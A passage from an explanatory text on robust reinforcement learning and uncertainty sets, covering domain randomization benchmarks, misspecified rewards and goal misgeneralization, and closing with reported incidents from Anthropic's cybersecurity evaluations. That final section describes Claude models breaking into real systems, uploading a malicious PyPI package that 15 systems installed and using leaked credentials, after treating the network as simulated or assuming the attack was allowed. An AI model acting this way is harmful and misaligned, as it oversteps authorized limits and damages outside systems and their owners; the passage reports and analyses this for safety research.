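| The designer specified the wrong reward | A set of reward functions | Features that separate good outcomes from bad ones |
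| The agent learned a different goal | Environments where the two goals require different behavior | Those environments, with the correct reward |
| Other agents adapt | A kernel that changes over time | Limits on what the others can do at each step |

### Changed physical parameters

Robust MDPs are best suited to shifts where the states stay the same and only the transition kernel changes, such as when a robot is heavier than its simulator assumed or walks on a more slippery floor. The usual alternative is domain randomization, which draws new physical parameters from a range before each training episode and maximizes the average return.

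Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *RRLS*, compared the two approaches on five simulated robots, each with three uncertain masses or friction levels. These sets are coupled, because a robot's mass is the same in every state. The standard algorithm was TD3. M2TD3 trains it against an adversary that picks the parameters, RARL against one that pushes the robot, and NR-MDP against one that interferes with its actions. The scores are relative, with TD3 at 0 and M2TD3 at 1:

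| Method | Worst case over the set | Average over the set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TD3 | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomization | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1 | 1 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| NR-MDP | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Domain randomization achieved about half of M2TD3's worst-case improvement and had the best average. Its worst-case score was lowest, at 0.04, on a humanoid that has to stand up, and highest, at 1.07, on a running robot. On the humanoid, the spread across training runs was several times the difference between the two methods, so that comparison is weak evidence. RARL trains against disturbing forces and NR-MDP against altered actions, but the tests changed masses and friction. This mismatch may explain why NR-MDP did worse than no robust training. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a robust method that earned higher returns than domain randomization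 and M2TD3 in all the environments tested.

A user of domain randomization also has to choose how widely to vary the simulator's parameters. Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, trained three algorithms on 18 simulated tasks with ranges of different widths. The narrowest range kept masses within 15% of nominal, and the widest ran from 0.5 to 1.8 times nominal. In tests with masses 15% to 30% from nominal, the two widest ranges did not consistently beat the narrower ones, although only they fully covered the test conditions. Hamed and colleagues suggest that wide variation makes the task harder to learn and leaves less practice in each condition. A robust method that trains a neural network could have the same problem and fail to find a good policy even if its uncertainty set contains the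 true model. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the important parameters first and randomizing only what remains uncertain.

For linear systems, *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) shows theoretically that domain randomization with a well-chosen sampling distribution matches planning on the estimated model when data are plentiful, and that both achieve the best possible rate. The paper also improves the bound on robust control's excess cost after N samples from 1/√N to 1/N, though it remains larger than the bound for domain randomization. When data are scarce, robust control has an advantage over planning on the estimated model because it can stabilize the system with a rougher estimate.

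Newer benchmarks cover more kinds of disturbance. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 60 tasks with disturbed observations, rewards and actions as well as changed dynamics. One robust algorithm, OMPO, did much worse when gravity and wind, or the robot's body shape, kept changing than when they stayed fixed. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collects 17 robust methods and reports tests with 273 disturbances. On average the robust methods beat the standard ones, but both got markedly worse as the shifts grew. The kind of shift a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did well, which is a reason to test a method on the shifts expected in use.

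### Events absent from training

Some uncertainty sets allow transitions that never occur under the nominal model. In the machine example, such a set can include a breakdown under gentle running because "broken" is already a state. If the machine could also catch fire, no distribution over "working" and "broken" could represent the fire.

The planner could add a catch-all state with a very low value. But if the adversary can send the process there with the same probability after every action, the set acts like a contamination set, and its only effect is to discount the future more heavily. To make the policy avoid the danger, the planner must specify which actions make it more likely, which requires some idea of what the danger is.

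Training on some disturbances can still help with others. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with language models that answer requests by calling software tools. A small, three-billion-parameter model was trained on misspelled requests, duplicate tool names and misleading tool descriptions, but never on failed tool calls. In a group of tests where the first tool call was made to fail, it recovered 41% of the time, compared with 32% for a model trained on clean tasks. Both models solved about 64% of the tasks when nothing went wrong, so the training closed roughly a quarter of the gap caused by the failed call.

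The model improved because it gave up less often. In 1,194 tests, the number with no second call fell from 380 to about 240, while wrong calls rose from 428 to about 462. Retrying is not always desirable, because one of the simulated errors was a lack of authorization, and the scoring still gave full credit for trying again.

Training on the disturbance itself helped more than training on other disturbances. With misleading information about a tool's cost or speed, accuracy was 18.8% after clean training, 23.0% after training on other disturbances, and 30.3% when the training data included this one. The training on disturbances was domain randomization, which gives no worst-case guarantee.

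### A misspecified reward

When the kernel is known and only the rewards are uncertain, the robust problem is convex, so solving it is easier than deciding which rewards belong in the set. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and coauthors treat the written reward as evidence of what its designer wants in the environments the designer had in mind. In their example, a robot crosses terrain to reach a target. The designer thought about grass and dirt but not lava, because the training maps had none. Many different rewards for lava are therefore consistent with the written reward, and the robot plans cautiously over all of them.

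Suppose each step has a reward of −1, a direct route takes 5 steps and crosses one square of lava, and a detour takes 9 steps. If crossing lava might reduce the return by up to 10 more, the direct route has a worst-case return of −15 and the detour −9, so the robust planner takes the detour. This works only if the robot can tell lava from other terrain. If its sensors register lava as dirt, every reward function in the uncertainty set assigns the two the same reward. The same caution makes the robot avoid harmless terrain that it has never seen.

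Language models often learn from a reward model fitted to people's choices between pairs of answers. A robust version could put an uncertainty set around the distribution of those choices, which would protect against a different mix of questions or raters. But if all the raters prefer a confident wrong answer to an honest "I don't know", reweighting their choices does not correct the error.

Tests with noisy rewards do not settle whether the method handles misspecified rewards either. Gu and colleagues added random errors to the safety costs that two algorithms observed, and one algorithm performed much better than the other. But the errors averaged zero, so the test did not cover a misspecified reward, which is wrong in the same direction every time.

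### A learned goal that differs from the intended one

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct, a failure called goal misgeneralization. In 2022, Langosco and coauthors trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin always lay at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents still ran skillfully to the end and often ignored the coin.

A robust MDP has no variable for the goal that a policy has learned. But its uncertainty set can include levels with the coin in other places, where a policy that only runs to the end does badly. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study a mouse in a maze whose cheese is usually in the corner. Their analysis shows why including such levels may not be enough. Suppose the returns are as follows:

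| Level | Go to the corner | Go to the cheese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese in the corner | 1 | 1 |
| Cheese elsewhere | 0 | 0.8 |
| Cheese behind a wall | 0 | 0 |
| Worst-case return | 0 | 0 |
| Largest regret | 0.8 | 0 |

Regret is the shortfall from the best possible return in the same level. Every policy has a worst-case return of 0 because of the level with the wall, so the usual robust objective cannot distinguish the two policies. Minimizing the largest regret picks the right one, which goes to the cheese. The best-effort rule from the previous section would also pick it, because going to the cheese is never worse and sometimes better.

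Average return is an even weaker safeguard. If the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training levels and elsewhere in 1%, always going to the corner loses only 0.008 on average. A training method that stops within 0.01 of the optimum could therefore return that policy. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of the levels the agent meets later, the same policy loses 0.72 on average.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose worst regret is within ε of the minimum is also within ε of optimal for every mix of levels. In their basic model, the policy can see which level it is in, so some policy has zero regret in every level, and any policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in each. If the policy cannot see the whole level, the bound also includes the regret that no single policy can avoid.

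In grid-world experiments, domain randomization led to goal misgeneralization. Methods that searched for high-regret levels did better but sometimes failed too. The theory assumes that these methods can find levels where the intended goal and the proxy goal differ, and that the reward is correct there. If the coin is at the end of every level available before deployment, we cannot tell from the agent's training returns whether it has learned to get the coin or to reach the end of the level.

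### Other agents that adapt

To a planner, other drivers or traders are part of the environment. If their behavior is fixed, it is part of the transition kernel, but if they learn, the kernel changes over time.

With a rectangular set, the guarantee still holds as long as people's behavior keeps each step's transition probabilities inside the set. A coupled set gives no such guarantee, because a kernel that changes over time can do more harm than any fixed kernel in the set. But planning with a rectangular set can be very pessimistic about people who are not hostile. For example, a robust driver would plan as if pedestrians always stepped out at the worst moment.

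Few experiments test agents that adapt. Gu and colleagues include a task in which a second robot arm obstructs the first, but their tests of cooperating agents mostly add random noise. In another of their tests, a standard algorithm did worse when a language model chose the errors in a simulated robot's observations than when the errors were random and of the same size. The basic theory doesn't cover false observations, because it assumes that the planner sees the true state.

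### Arguments for and against relying on the set

Users can check an explicit uncertainty set for mistakes. For example, the published RRLS table for a hopping robot lists a torso mass range of 0.1 to 3.0 but a reference value of 3.53, so the set excludes the nominal model. For a small problem with a rectangular set, users can also compute a policy's worst-case return exactly rather than rely on random tests to find the worst model. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) notes that many methods for larger problems only approximate the worst case because exact evaluation takes too much computation.

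Critics object that someone still has to choose the set, and the choice matters a great deal. *Pessimism Principle Can Be Effective* (2025) compares robust methods on a simulated recycling robot. A method whose set accounted for the likely shift earned 134 in the mildest test and 55 in the harshest, while a standard distributionally robust method earned 54 and 51. One reply is to have an algorithm construct the set, and *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (2022) describes how to learn an adversarial one from a single nominal environment. The learned set shows which changes would hurt the policy, but one environment contains little information about which changes will happen. The method of Herremans and colleagues lets users postpone the choice until after training, when they may know more about where the agent will work.

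The guarantee also weakens gradually outside the set. The error bound from the first section implies that, with rewards between 0 and 10 and a discount factor of 0.9, a kernel within 0.001 of some model in the set can reduce the guaranteed return by at most 0.9. For larger shifts, an agent could instead learn to recognize when to stop. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) takes this approach for agents that imitate an expert, and allows arbitrary changes in the dynamics.

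Large sets can also make the planner do nothing. Suppose the machine's operator can switch it off for a reward of zero, and an accident gives a reward of −1,000 and ends the process. Gentle running gives a reward of 9 per step, so if the set allows an accident probability above 0.9% per step, the robust choice is to switch the machine off. About 330 steps without an accident would be enough to rule out a probability that high with 95% confidence, but the operator can't collect those data while the machine is off. Switching it off may still be right if accidents could be that common. If the machine is already in use, the operator can apply the baseline criterion from the previous section, which compares a new policy with the current one instead of with zero.

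A wider set of kernels cannot add a missing state, such as the fire in the earlier example. Ordinary MDPs have the same limitation, so this is no reason to prefer non-robust planning. But the word "robust" can give false confidence about events that nobody put in the model.

### An illustration: models that treated the internet as a simulation

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described tests in which its Claude language models broke into real systems. Anthropic's follow-up, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), added a fourth incident and revised the explanation. The case only illustrates the problem of choosing an uncertainty set, because Anthropic did not train these models as robust MDPs.

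The models had to find a secret on a target machine. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

Suppose uploading the package earns 1 toward the task but does harm worth 100 if the network is real, and stopping is worth 0. An agent that maximizes expected return uploads whenever it puts the probability of a real network below 1%. A robust agent uploads if its uncertainty set contains only simulated networks. If the set includes a real network, the agent stops, because uploading has a worst-case value of −99.

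The robust agent's choice does not depend on the probability it assigns to the network being real, which matters because that estimate can be biased. In July, Anthropic said that the models appeared to have believed they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased toward that belief despite considerable evidence against it.

The uncertainty set would have contained the real situation only if it included a model in which the network was real despite what the instructions said. That model's states would have had to include outside systems, and its reward would have had to count harm to them. Neither the training nor the tests prepared the AI models well for this situation. Many of the training environments were simulations, which Anthropic thinks may have biased the AI models toward assuming they were in one. The tests before release never combined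 mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real with a task that had no permitted solution.

Adding a real network to the uncertainty set would not have addressed every incident. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack. Because the uncertainty was about what the task permitted, the set would have needed a reward function that penalized unauthorized attacks. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with clues that the attack was unauthorized, the model went ahead with the attack much less often.

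Mythos 5 is a harder case for the method. When Anthropic edited the evidence to make it more obvious that the network was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions did not change meaningfully. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This suggests that it gave too little weight to harm, a problem that a larger set of kernels would not correct.

An agent that always planned for a real network would also refuse the exercise when the network was simulated. It could first check whether the network is real, but it can reach the wrong answer. An internal research model spent a long time testing the network and wrongly concluded that it was on a replica of the whole internet. It stopped its attack when it later realized the mistake, but in most reruns it carried on.

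Anthropic's response includes training on impossible tasks that reward only accepting failure. A version of Mythos 5 trained on more of these tasks averaged about 2.8 on a biased-reasoning scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model. In a simulated repeat of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so these rates may not predict what the models would do on a real network.
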